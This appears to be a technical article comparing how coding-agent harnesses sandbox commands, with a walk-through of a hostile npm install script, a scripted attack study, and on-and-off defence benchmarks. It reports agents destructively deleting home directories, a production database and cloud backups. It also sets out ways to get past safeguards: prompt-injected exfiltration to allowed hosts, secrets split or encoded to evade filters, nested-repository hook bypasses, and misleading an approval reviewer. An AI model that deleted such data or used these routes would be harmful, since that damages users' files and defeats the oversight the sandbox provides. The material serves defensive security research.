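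Cursor's defaults allow connections to GitHub, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.public.blob.vercel-storage.com`. The last two patterns cover services where customers store files. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that `~/.ssh` is always readable under the default read setting. These defaults appear to let a sandboxed command read a private key and upload it to storage that an attacker rents. Since version 3.23, released in October 2026, users can choose a "Workspace" read setting, which leaves only the list of known servers in `~/.ssh` readable. They can also drop the built-in hosts and use only their own list.

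A finer filter must inspect the contents of each request. Docker offers network rules for its sandboxes that match an HTTP request's method and path, so a user can allow only part of a service. If the traffic is encrypted, a proxy must decrypt it first, and programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Anthropic recommends a custom proxy of this kind to users who need stronger guarantees.

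*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simpler policy for the company's own staff. The policy allows expected hosts, such as `*.openai.com`, blocks `pastebin.com` and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Because there are hundreds of other text-sharing sites, blocking one would achieve little without the approval rule, which covers the rest.

The proxy may not cover the agent's other tools. Claude Code's built-in WebFetch tool runs outside the sandbox under permission rules, and `allowedDomains` does not limit it. Zed applies host limits to both its agent's fetch tool and terminal commands.

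### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

A command cannot read a secret that is never in the sandbox. Claude Code on the web, which runs each session on a remote machine, applies this to Git. When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, a push worked as follows:

1. The Git program in the sandbox contacts a proxy outside and identifies itself with a credential made for this purpose, which has limited scope.
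2. The proxy verifies the credential and the contents of the Git request. It checks, for example, that the push goes only to the configured branch.
3. The proxy attaches the user's real authentication token and sends the request to GitHub.

Malicious code in the session cannot steal the GitHub token, because the token is never in the session. The code can still push bad changes to the permitted branch, so someone has to review that branch before merging it.

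Claude Code can do something similar on a developer's own computer. If the user masks an environment variable such as `GH_TOKEN`, sandboxed commands get a placeholder. When a command sends the placeholder to `api.github.com`, the proxy replaces it with the real token. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the request, which requires a setting that Anthropic still calls experimental. The proxy supplies each token to every allowed domain unless the user lists the hosts that may receive it. Files can also be masked, but only on Linux and WSL2. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead, and tools that need it stop working.

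Codex's cloud version has a set-up phase that can use secrets and the network to install dependencies, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a proxy that adds credentials to approved requests. It warns that a secrets manager does not protect a secret if the developer copies it into the agent's environment, where the agent's code can read it.

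### From a blocked command to a rerun

Sandboxes routinely block harmless commands, so the harness needs a way to continue. When a command is blocked, its error goes back to the model. The agent may then find another method or request escalation. If a user or an automated reviewer approves the request, the harness reruns the command with wider access. Otherwise, it tells the agent that the request was denied.

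The model first has to recognise that the sandbox caused an ordinary-looking error. An agent that sees "Network is unreachable" might reasonably try again. Haugland reports that when Cursor compared agents with and without the sandbox on its internal benchmark, the sandboxed agents kept retrying the same command without asking for different permissions.

Cursor had already rewritten the shell tool's description to explain the sandbox and how to request more access, but this was not enough. The company then changed command results to include the restriction that caused a failure and, sometimes, a recommendation to request escalation. According to Haugland, agents recovered "far more gracefully" and benchmark results improved significantly, though he gives no figures. Claude Code now also includes the denied host in a failed command's result.

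The Codex source code change *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead* includes prompt text that tells the model to rerun an important command with approval if the sandbox caused it to fail. The model must supply a justification, which the user can read before deciding. Because the model that requests approval also writes the justification, a manipulated agent can write a persuasive one.

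#### Review by a second model

In Codex, a user can pass these decisions to a separate reviewer agent. Commands that stay inside the sandbox don't go to the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also inspect files, though it rarely does.

If the reviewer refuses, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a safer method or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer still checks that retry and may refuse again.

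*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests, in which the reviewer approved 99.1% of escalation requests in a sample of the company's internal traffic. That figure measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved every request would score 100%.

The safety figures come from synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent would have transferred data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say many of those extra misses were not serious. They also report that human and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it doesn't protect against a model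 that deliberately makes a harmful request look ordinary. The reviewer is useful for routine requests, but it cannot give the guarantee that a kernel limit gives.

Cursor's default mode also sends escalation requests to a small model, which can read a script before judging the command that runs it. Claude Code has a similar classifier in its auto mode.

#### Rules that let a command leave without review

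Users can also approve commands in advance, which is the easiest way to defeat the sandbox by accident. OpenAI's staff rules are narrow, letting `kubectl get` and a few similar commands run outside the sandbox without approval. But Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run any program it writes outside the sandbox.

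In Claude Code, a rule such as `Bash(curl *)` approves both the ordinary command and a retry outside the sandbox. Someone who added the rule to avoid prompts may not expect it to remove the network limits. The mode that skips all permission prompts lets the agent retry commands outside the sandbox without asking, and it allows connections to unlisted hosts unless a stricter setting forbids them. A user who turns on this mode and hopes the sandbox will make it safe has therefore still allowed the agent to run commands outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents this, except for commands that the user has explicitly excluded from the sandbox.

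### What an approval grants

Two permission prompts may look alike but allow very different things. If the user adds a host, the command can reach that host and the file limits stay in place. If the user instead approves a run outside the sandbox, the command gets the developer's full rights, even if it only needed one download.

| | Adds access and keeps the sandbox | Runs wholly outside the sandbox |
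|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October 2026) | One host, for the session or permanently; in auto mode, named hosts for one command | Retries with `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`; commands in `excludedCommands` |
| Codex (March to May 2026) | `WithAdditionalPermissions`, for one command | `RequireEscalated`; commands that match an allow rule |
| Cursor (2026) | Possibly a request for `network` alone | Reruns after a sandbox failure |
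| Zed | Named hosts, any host, named paths, or all writes except Git data | A separate permission to run without the sandbox |

The Codex names come from *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics* (Cunningham, 2026), which fixed a confusing function. Its name suggested that it detected only the narrower permission, but it also returned "true" for a run outside the sandbox. Another change, by Michael Bolin, appears in *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex's code. Before that change, an approval could make Codex rerun a command but could not include the limits that should still apply. In one experimental part of Codex, some scripts could therefore lose their sandbox when they ran again, a kind of failure that users can't prevent by reading the prompt carefully.

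Cursor's case is less certain. Its documentation describes reruns outside the sandbox. *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a user's forum post, reports that the agent can request `network` by itself, and that approval then overrides the domain rules in `sandbox.json`. The post does not establish whether the file limits stay in place. Another forum thread, *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, shows how the approval check and the domain filter can confuse users. A user had allowed `api.github.com`, but Cursor still would not run `gh pr list` automatically. A reply explained that Cursor decides whether a command needs approval before running it, and applies the domain filter only once it is running.

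Zed separates permissions most clearly. Its prompt distinguishes between access to a network host, access to a path and running without the sandbox. The user can grant each for one action, for the conversation or permanently. Git data stays read-only under every sandboxed permission, so the agent must leave the sandbox to commit.

### A package with a hostile install script

Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test and decides that the project needs a missing package, but the package is malicious. When npm installs it, its install script tries to add a line to `~/.zshrc`, read the developer's SSH key and send it to the attacker, write a Git hook, and edit the project's code.

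A typical default policy lets the agent read almost anywhere but write only in the workspace, and it protects Git hooks. It also blocks all internet hosts, so the agent can't download the package and the script never runs. If the package is already on the disk, the script runs inside the sandbox as a child process of npm. It can read the key and edit the code, but the other three steps fail.

The more likely course is that the download fails and the agent asks for access. The outcome then depends on which kind of access the user approves:

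| The script tries to | User allows only the registry | User lets the install run outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Change `~/.zshrc` | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Read the SSH key | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Send the key to the attacker's server | Blocked unless someone approves that host | Succeeds |
| Write a Git hook | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Edit project code | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the middle column, Claude Code would show a second prompt when the script tried to contact the attacker's server. An unfamiliar host during an installation is a good reason to refuse, but a user who has just approved one host for the same command may approve this one too.

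The script may not need the attacker's server. npm's public registry accepts uploads at the same hostname that serves downloads, so a script carrying the attacker's publishing token could put the key in a new package and publish it. A filter that checks only hostnames would allow the upload, but one that also checks the HTTP method could block it and still permit downloads. Adding `~/.ssh` to the denied reads would protect this key with either filter.

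The edit to the project code succeeds in both columns, and it can be used to get around the other blocks. If the script adds lines to a test file to send the SSH key to the attacker, those lines fail in the sandbox but work once the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal. Zed warns that the developer may not have to run anything, because some editor tools execute project code automatically, such as `rust-analyzer`, which runs a kind of Rust code called a procedural macro as soon as it analyses the project. Zed also describes a way around its protection for Git hooks. The agent creates a nested repository with its own Git settings, and a shell prompt that displays Git status may run a program named in those settings every time the prompt appears.

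## Attack tests: what a workspace sandbox stops and what gets through

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran 74 scripted attacks on a Mac under different defences, including some similar to the hypothetical hostile npm package. All 74 succeeded when there was no defence. A command allowlist, which lets the agent use only approved commands, paths and hosts, reduced that to 66, and adding a typical command sandbox reduced it to 56. Two attacks succeeded against Commey's own design, and 14 more ended with a request waiting for a human reviewer.

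The figure of 56, which looks bad for workspace sandboxes, depends heavily on which attacks Commey chose and what the tested sandbox left out.

The paper's title refers to a gap between what a check inspects and what a command then affects. For example, a rule that protects `.env` by name may still let a command reach that file through a symbolic link called `config.txt`. Commey argues that many of the flaws researchers disclosed in coding agents in 2025 and 2026 follow this pattern, in which a check approves a name and a later step acts on a different object.

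### Starting from a compromised agent

Commey assumes that a prompt injection has already succeeded and that the attacker controls the model, the harness and any code the agent runs, so the test doesn't measure whether a model falls for an injection. The attacker also knows the rules and may have planted files in the project beforehand, as the author of a malicious repository could. Commey treats the kernel, the person who wrote the rules and the person who answers approval prompts as trustworthy.

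Scripts issued the requests instead of a language model, so the tests measure failures of enforcement separately from how often an injection works. The results therefore don't show how often a real agent would attempt such requests.

The target was a small Python project whose `.env` file held a database password and an access key. A home directory outside the project held an SSH key and a shell start-up file, and a second agent had its own workspace. Every secret was a unique string, and local servers recorded whatever they received. After each attack, a script checked for the intended effect, such as a secret in a server's log, a changed file outside the workspace or an unwanted commit. These checks are better evidence than a defence's own report that it blocked something.

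Eight attacks planted a file for another program to run later. For three of them, the script then ran Git or the planted interpreter outside any sandbox, as a developer would. The other five needed an interactive editor or another agent to trigger them, so the script checked only that the harmful file was in place.

Commey modelled the allowlist on the default permission modes of existing agents. It allowed relative paths, a fixed set of Git subcommands and a list of hosts, without prompting a human for approval. The command sandbox applied a Seatbelt profile to every program the agent started. Those programs could read anything but write only in the workspace and a temporary directory, and they had no network access. The agent process itself ran without restrictions.

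| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against the allowlist | Succeeded against the allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded against Commey's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5 held for review) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2 held) |
| Files for other programs to run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5 held) |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1 held) |
| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
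| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The agent process acting directly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1 held) |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 (14 held) |

The command sandbox stopped ten attacks that the allowlist missed. All ten are in the first two rows and are the kind one would expect it to stop. The kernel blocked Python code that tried to add a line to the shell start-up file, open its own connection or contact a privileged local service. Some hostile Git hooks and filters ran, but inside the sandbox, where they could not affect anything beyond the workspace.

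### What the command sandbox let through

The largest gap was that sandboxed programs could open files containing secrets. Of the 19 attacks that got past the sandbox in the first two rows, 14 read either the SSH key in the home directory or the `.env` file in the project. The default settings of Codex, Claude Code and Zed share this weakness to varying degrees.

Commey counts such an attack as a success once the secret reaches the agent, even if it goes no further. This scoring would be harsh if the agent had no way to send the secret out, but in this test the agent's own web request tool ran outside the sandbox and could post to any allowed host. That is also why the sandbox made no difference to the network row.

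Other attacks also succeeded because the agent process was unconfined. Three file-system attacks used a link in the project to make the agent's file tool read or write outside the project. In the ten direct attacks, the process itself acted without restriction, for example by reading the SSH key or opening its own connections.

Some of these losses are more worrying than others. A prompt injection normally lets the attacker choose what the model requests, such as a file edit or a web page, but it doesn't by itself let the attacker run code inside the harness. The ten direct attacks would need something more, perhaps a flaw in the harness or a malicious extension loaded into it. Commey deliberately treats the harness as compromised, but most product sandboxes were not built for that case.

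All eight attacks that left a file for another program to use later succeeded, because that program ran outside the sandbox. Zed lists language servers, extensions, tasks and ordinary terminal tabs among the parts of its editor that the agent's sandbox doesn't cover.

Protected paths are the usual defence, but somebody has to list the dangerous files. Some programs recognise a directory by its contents, so a rule that protects its usual name misses a copy under another name. No list can protect the tests and build files that the developer will run, because the agent has to edit them. Commey concludes that only reviewing the change can catch harmful code in those files, and Zed advises users to review the diff before they commit.

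### Ten disclosed flaws

Ten of the 74 attacks reproduce flaws that security researchers published in 2025 and 2026. Commey rebuilt the mechanism of each one in the test environment and did not run the affected products. All ten succeeded against the allowlist alone.

| Disclosed flaw | Agents affected | Allowlist and command sandbox | Commey's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options that make a "read-only" command write files or run code | Claude Code | Stopped | Blocked |
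| A Git display command that rewrites the repository's settings | Codex | Succeeded | Blocked |
| A nested repository with hostile settings | GitHub's Copilot CLI | Stopped | Held for review |
| Hostile settings in the project's own repository | Seven agents | Stopped | Blocked |
| Git data in a directory with an unusual name | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
| A replaced Python interpreter that the editor runs | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
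| An editor task that starts when the folder opens | Google's Antigravity | Succeeded | Held for review |
| A hook in an agent's project settings | Cursor | Succeeded | Held for review |
| Access to a privileged local service | Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI | Stopped | Blocked |
| A file edit that follows a link out of the project | Six assistants | Succeeded | Blocked |

The command sandbox stopped four of the ten attacks. In those four, the harmful code needed access outside the workspace and ran in a program the agent had started. The other six changed a file inside the workspace or used the agent's unconfined file tool to follow a link.

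The replays are probably the most useful part of the study for judging real products, because people outside the study found these flaws in agents that developers were using. But the replays are drawn from attacks that worked, since researchers seldom publish attacks that a sandbox stopped.

### Why 56 of 74 is not a failure rate

Commey chose attacks that exploit the difference between a name and the object it refers to. A different selection could have produced almost any percentage. For example, if the suite had included a hundred more ways for a Python script to write to `~/.zshrc`, the command sandbox would have stopped them all, and the attack success rate against it would have fallen from 76% to 32%.

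Eleven of the attacks forge or replay a signed request, or misuse an approval. The allowlist and the command sandbox had neither signatures nor approvals, so these attacks succeeded automatically. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but the command sandbox's result is still not much better, at 45 of 63.

The command sandbox is also Commey's model of the deployed ones, and it lacks the protected paths that Codex, Cursor and Zed have. Codex's rule for `.git` should stop a sandboxed command from rewriting the repository's settings. The Cursor profile that Haugland published protects `.vscode` and `.code-workspace` files, both of which can configure the editor. Three of the published flaws still affected Cursor through files in the workspace, so protected paths would improve the score but not make it perfect.

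The model seems stricter than the products were in at least one respect. Its ban on network access also covered local sockets, so it stopped the attack on a privileged local service that had worked against Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

The total is therefore a poor guide to any one product. The individual failures are more informative, because a reader can check whether a product's settings would prevent each one.

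### Deciding on the file instead of its name

Commey's remedy, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, puts the whole agent in a sandbox. The agent process can't open project files, start programs or use the network. It can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that does these things for it. Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is really a link to `.env`:

1. The agent signs the request and sends it. The broker checks the signature and rejects any request that it has already handled.
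2. The broker follows the link, as the kernel would, and finds `.env`. It notes the file's inode number, which identifies the file itself, whatever name leads to it.
3. The broker applies its rules to `.env`. Reading a file that probably holds credentials needs approval, so the broker holds the request.
4. The reviewer sees a request to read `.env`, not `config.txt`, and approves it.
5. The agent sends the request again with the approval's number. The broker works out afresh which file the name leads to. If somebody has pointed the link elsewhere in the meantime, the approval no longer matches.
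6. The broker opens the file one directory at a time, refuses to follow any link on the way, and compares the inode number with the one it noted. If they match, it returns the contents.

An approval works once, for one agent, and expires after ten minutes. For a Git commit, it also covers only the exact changes the agent has staged (marked for inclusion). Otherwise, an agent could get approval to commit a corrected typo, then stage a backdoor and commit both. Commey's first version had this flaw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests similar misuse outside coding, including reusing an approval to send an 80-dollar payment twice.

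The broker can't predict everything a program will do, so it runs each program in another sandbox generated from the same rules. This second sandbox is much stricter than the command sandbox in the comparison. The program can read only the workspace, its own toolchain and system libraries. It can't start other programs or do anything that would need approval.

Commey also removed defences one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest effect of any single defence on requests that went through the broker. Without the path rules in the programs' sandbox, 7 more attacks succeeded. When the agent process ran outside its own sandbox, all ten direct attacks succeeded because the agent could bypass the broker.

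Some defences overlap. One attack swaps a directory for a link while the broker is opening a file. Opening the path one directory at a time was enough to stop this attack in all ten trials, and so was the ban on starting other programs. With both defences removed, the attack succeeded in all ten trials.

While building the suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the broker, seven of them gaps between a name and an object. The final version fixes all eight. Finding these flaws is a good reason to believe that the problem is hard to avoid. It is also a reason to discount the score of 2 out of 74, because the attacks helped shape the design they then tested. Commey says that extending the suite kept turning up new aliases, and an independent attacker would probably find more.

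### What the broker costs

To measure task utility, Commey gave each defence 46 single operations, such as editing a file or running a Python test, and 7 longer workflows. The allowlist with the command sandbox completed all of them without an approval prompt. The broker completed 43 of the 46 operations, with 8 approval prompts, and 4 of the 7 workflows.

The three failed operations were starting another program from Python, creating a virtual environment (a project's private set of Python packages) and reading the project's environment settings through Python. The failed workflows needed a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and `git commit -a`, which commits edits without a separate staging step.

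The most serious drawback is the ban on starting other programs, which build tools and `npm test` do all the time. A developer whose agent can't run them will soon switch the system off. Commey acknowledges that the ban is blunt, but relaxing it is awkward because it also helps guarantee that nothing changes a file between the check and its use. Speed is less of an obstacle, since the broker adds only about 4 milliseconds to a simple request.

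The safety and utility figures are also based on different assumptions about the reviewer. The 14 held attacks count as unsuccessful because nobody answered the approval requests. In the utility test, a simulated reviewer approved every request. If that reviewer had also handled the attacks, up to 14 more might have succeeded, for a total of 16. A stricter reviewer would have stopped more work in the utility test. Commey did not study how accurately people answer these prompts or how soon they tire of them.

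The prototype works only on macOS, and Commey tested it with scripted requests on one small Python project. Nobody has yet shown that a commercial agent can do a day's work through it.

### Secrets in permitted traffic

Both successful attacks against the broker sent the access key to an allowed host. One encoded the key and the other sent it in two halves. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, and neither version matched. Commey had excluded this kind of leak from the design's guarantees and included the two attacks to show this limit.

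Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, found the same problem with a coding agent that had to upload a status report. The sandbox blocked the network, and a mediator outside it sent approved requests on the agent's behalf. This restored legitimate uploads, but the mediator also sent secrets that the agent had added to them because of an injected instruction. A filter that checked for complete lines from the secret data let all the legitimate uploads through, but two attacks evaded it by sending the secret value without the beginning of its line.

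Singh and Srinivasa then tried a strict rule about what an upload could contain. In 12 runs it blocked both attacks, but it also rejected two harmless reports that were formatted differently. A version that allowed for formatting differences accepted both reports and still blocked the attacks, but it was tested in only four runs. The approach seems promising for a status report, whose contents somebody can specify in advance, but it is much harder to apply to a `git push` of new code.

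The more general remedies are to track where secret data goes or to avoid giving one agent both secrets and a way to send them out. Commey's broker can help with the second by giving different agents different tools.

### A deleted home directory

An agent can also destroy files when no attacker is involved. On 10 July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model then powering Codex, had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The French news report *OpenAI reconnaît que GPT-5.6 peut supprimer accidentellement des fichiers* reproduces his post.

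OpenAI investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, called a handful of reports of deleted files. He said the deletions most commonly occurred in full access mode, with the sandbox and automatic review both off (reproduced in Willison, 2026). By his account, the model tried to change the `HOME` variable to point to a temporary directory, then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and promised extra safeguards.

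`HOME` holds the path to the user's home directory, where many programs keep settings and caches, so it is reasonable to give a test a temporary `HOME`. But the new value applies only to the process that sets it and its children. If the agent sets it in one command and deletes `$HOME` in another, the second command may still have the original value. Sottiaux doesn't give the exact commands, so this sequence is a guess. It would be an accidental case of the confusion between name and object that Commey describes.

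A workspace sandbox would have prevented most of the damage, because the kernel would have blocked deletions outside the project and the temporary directories. Projects usually sit inside the home directory, so a command that deletes everything there might still have deleted the project's files, which the sandbox leaves writable. Codex keeps `.git` read-only, which would have saved the committed work. Anyone who had started Codex in the home directory would have had much less protection, because the whole directory would have been the workspace.

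The problem also occurs with models other than OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude wrote a clean-up script for the developer Sebastien Guillemot and tested whether the script would avoid deleting his home directory. The script passed, but the test's own clean-up step used the same variable name and deleted the directory. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the workspace would have blocked most of that deletion too.

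Limits on local file writes don't protect data stored elsewhere. Three days after Shumer's post, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his entire production database, which Sottiaux's explanation about `HOME` doesn't obviously account for. PocketOS, a software company, is a clearer case. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports a post by its founder, Jeremy Crane, who said that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway, along with the latest backups. The agent used Railway's API, so limits on local writes would not have stopped it. Blocking network access would have, unless Railway was already on the domain allowlist, where a developer who deploys there might well have put it.

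## On-and-off trials: effects on attack success and completed work

Commey's attacks were scripted, so they could not show how a language model responds to a planted instruction during real work. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, ran coding agents on the same tasks with a defence on and off, and counted both the attacks that succeeded and the work the agents completed.

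The study used six harnesses: Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, even though Codex and Claude Code normally run their makers' own models. The 23 tasks covered nine kinds of defence, with two to four tasks for each. Every combination of task, harness and setting ran ten times, for a total of 2,500 trials and 589 hours of agent time.

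Each trial starts in a fresh Docker container with a copy of the project. The user's request is legitimate, but material the agent finds while working presents a harmful step as part of the job. In one task, the user wants a scheduler that retries failed jobs, and the maintenance notes describe purging the job queue as necessary for the repair. After the agent stops, one set of checks examines the requested work and another looks for the attacker's intended effects. Both use files, databases, server records and logged events rather than the agent's account.

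Four of the nine defences matter most here. Auto-approve is the odd one out, because switching it on removes protection.

| Setting | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task utility, off | Task utility, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path restriction | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Auto-approve | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

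The rows come from different tasks, so comparing them requires care. The percentages are based on checks, and a trial can pass most of its checks without finishing the job.

### Path restriction halves attacks only on average

The path-restriction tasks include processing reimbursement claims and compacting a database's storage. In each one, planted instructions add a final step that writes or deletes files outside the permitted directories. On average, path restriction stopped about half of these attacks and cost no work, but no single harness behaved like the average:

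| Harness | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task utility, off | Task utility, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| gptme | 90.0% | 0% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| Claude Code | 97.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen Code | 92.5% | 90.0% | 80.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemini CLI | not run | 95.0% | not run | 76.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | not run | 90.0% | not run | 83.9% |

Zhu and colleagues found no supported way to switch off path restriction in Gemini CLI or Copilot, so those two ran only with it on, and the average excludes them. Including them would raise the average attack success rate with the restriction on from 46.9% to 62%.

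The paper says which setting the researchers switched in Codex but not in Claude Code, so this table does not prove that Claude Code's sandbox is useless. In Codex, "on" typically means `sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"` and "off" means `danger-full-access`, so the Codex row is a real trial of a workspace sandbox enforced by the operating system. All 40 attacks succeeded with the sandbox off and none succeeded with it on, while the agent completed about as much work either way.

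The paper's appendices do not list which Claude Code setting the researchers switched on and off. Its ratings classify Claude Code's path restriction as active by default, with an option to turn it off. Claude Code's sandbox is opt-in, so the researchers probably switched something else, perhaps the permission rules for the agent's built-in file tools. Those rules would not stop a program that the agent starts from writing outside the allowed paths.

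A similar bypass occurred in the trials of command allowlists. Qwen Code refused to run a planted checking program, so the agent ran it through Python, which was on the allowlist. That trial passed all six checks on the legitimate work and all three attack checks.

Or the researchers may have enabled Claude Code's sandbox, but it failed to start inside Docker. By default, Claude Code would then have run the commands without it. This seems less likely, because Claude Code blocked every attack in the network trials, which also ran in containers. But the paper doesn't establish that those trials used the same sandbox. The 97.5% is therefore weak evidence about Claude Code's sandbox in either direction.

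gptme's restriction worked as well as Codex's, but the paper doesn't explain how gptme enforces it. The results therefore don't show that only an operating-system sandbox can stop these attacks.

Task utility also doesn't fully measure the effort an agent uses. With its sandbox on, Codex used about 20% more input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to do the same amount of work, and gptme used more than three times as many. Claude Code used 18% fewer, but its setting had no effect on attacks, so differences of around a fifth, including Codex's, may be due to chance.

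### Network isolation and the dependency repair

With network isolation on, attack success fell from 100% to zero in Codex and Claude Code. Across all six harnesses, only 2 of 240 attack checks succeeded, both in gptme. The typical switch for Codex was the `network_access` setting inside `workspace-write`, so the file limits would have been in place throughout.

One of the two tasks, Dependency Lock Repair, asks the agent to repair a Node.js project's dependencies, which includes downloading packages from a registry. The attack runs automatically during the installation. With the network open, a trial goes like this:

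1. The agent starts the installation.
2. The registry supplies the packages.
3. The installation triggers a hidden callback, which sends data to the attacker's server.
4. The agent finishes the repair, and the project's own checks pass.

With network isolation on, the attack fails at the second step. In a representative Claude Code trial, the network policy blocked the connection to the registry, so the package never downloaded and the callback never ran. The agent still repaired the code well enough to pass all four local checks.

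Attacks succeeded in all 20 checks across Claude Code's ten trials with the sandbox off, and in none of the 20 across its ten trials with the sandbox on. Turning the sandbox on also reduced the number of passed checks on the requested work from 48 out of 50 (96%) to 38 (76%). That drop of 20 percentage points understates the damage, because a developer who asked for working dependencies would be unlikely to consider the job three-quarters done when the packages never installed.

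The isolation prevented the theft by preventing the installation. These trials therefore measure how much having no network at all hinders work, not how much an allowlist that includes the registry would.

Across both tasks and all six harnesses, the agents passed 162 fewer checks on their legitimate work with the sandbox on, and 161 of those checks needed the network. Zhu and colleagues' totals imply that passes on network-dependent checks fell from 163 to 2 out of 180, while passes on local code checks fell from 437 to 436 out of 480.

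With isolation on, the agents used about 40% more tokens and completed less work. Input tokens for the two tasks together rose from 91 million to 129 million, and output tokens from 1.9 million to 2.6 million. The paper doesn't explain the increase, but agents repeating failed downloads or looking for workarounds would produce it.

Input tokens rose about sixfold in Qwen Code and doubled in Codex, but fell by a third in gptme. Output tokens rose in all six harnesses. Comparing each harness with itself is safer than comparing it with the others, because *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of harness alone can change token cost 40-fold while changing the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points.

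### Read-only mode and auto-approve

Read-only mode reduced completed work the most and had few attacks left to prevent, since only 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without it. For Codex, the typical comparison was between `workspace-write` and `read-only`, so the "off" trials already ran in a workspace sandbox. Switching to `read-only` prevented one successful attack in 20 trials and cut task utility from 79.4% to 40.6%.

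Nearly all of the loss came from Takeaway Ordering, a task that requires changes to a program, where task utility fell from 82% to 25% across the six harnesses. In Bike Dispatch Audit, which is mainly analysis, it fell only from 54% to 50%. Read-only mode reduces completed work only slightly when the user wants an answer about the code, but it is the wrong setting for changing the code.

Turning on auto-approve raised task utility by 18.3 points and attack success by 66.4 points. In the trials with it off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the approval prompts.

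The gain in completed work was very uneven. Qwen Code's task utility rose from 50.0% to 94.6%, and gptme's and Copilot's rose by about 30 points each. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were already near 95% with the reviewer, so auto-approve barely raised their utility, but attack success in Gemini CLI rose from 3.3% to 100%. In Codex, attack success was already 81.7% with the reviewer, which suggests that many of the harmful steps either never triggered a prompt or were approved by the reviewing model.

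A workspace sandbox is supposed to make it safer to work with fewer approval prompts, so the most useful trial would combine auto-approve with file and network limits. Zhu and colleagues changed one defence at a time, so their results don't show how much of the 95.6% a complete sandbox would have prevented.

### How far the cost depends on the tasks

In the path-restriction tasks, the user's work is inside the workspace and the attack reaches outside it, so restricting access to the workspace blocks only the attack. The legitimate download and the theft in the network tasks both need the network, so blocking all network access stops both.

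The measured loss of legitimate work in the network trials depends on how the researchers designed the tasks. Just over a quarter of the checks on that work needed the network, and the loss was 24.5 points. The same results would imply a loss of about 0.2 points if none of the checks had needed the network, and nearly 90 points if all of them had. Path restriction could also have shown a large loss if one of its tasks had needed `kubectl` to write its settings in the home directory.

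*Permission Denied* is a useful cross-check because its 89 tasks come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark designed without these limits in mind. It tests twelve model-harness pairs at three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent has administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk. At the second, it runs as an ordinary user. The strictest level also makes most of the disk outside the workspace read-only, removes further privileges and limits the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use.

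*Permission Denied* reports that all twelve pairs completed less work at the strictest level than at the first, with losses between 7.1 and 18.3 points. Most of the loss came from removing the agent's administrator rights rather than from sandboxing. Average task success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% when the agent became an ordinary user, and then only to 59.4% under the strictest policy.

On a developer's own computer, a coding agent usually runs as an ordinary user already, so the last step, about 2 points, is the better estimate of what file limits and a generous allowlist add. The estimate is rough, because four of the twelve pairs scored higher at the strictest level than at the second, and chance alone could account for a difference of this size. Tasks that had already failed at the second level also had little room to score lower at the strictest.

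The allowlist probably explains much of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' network trials. It includes the main registries for npm and Python packages, so an agent could still install most of what it needed. When a source was blocked, there was often another route, and most of the remaining difficulty was in finding it.

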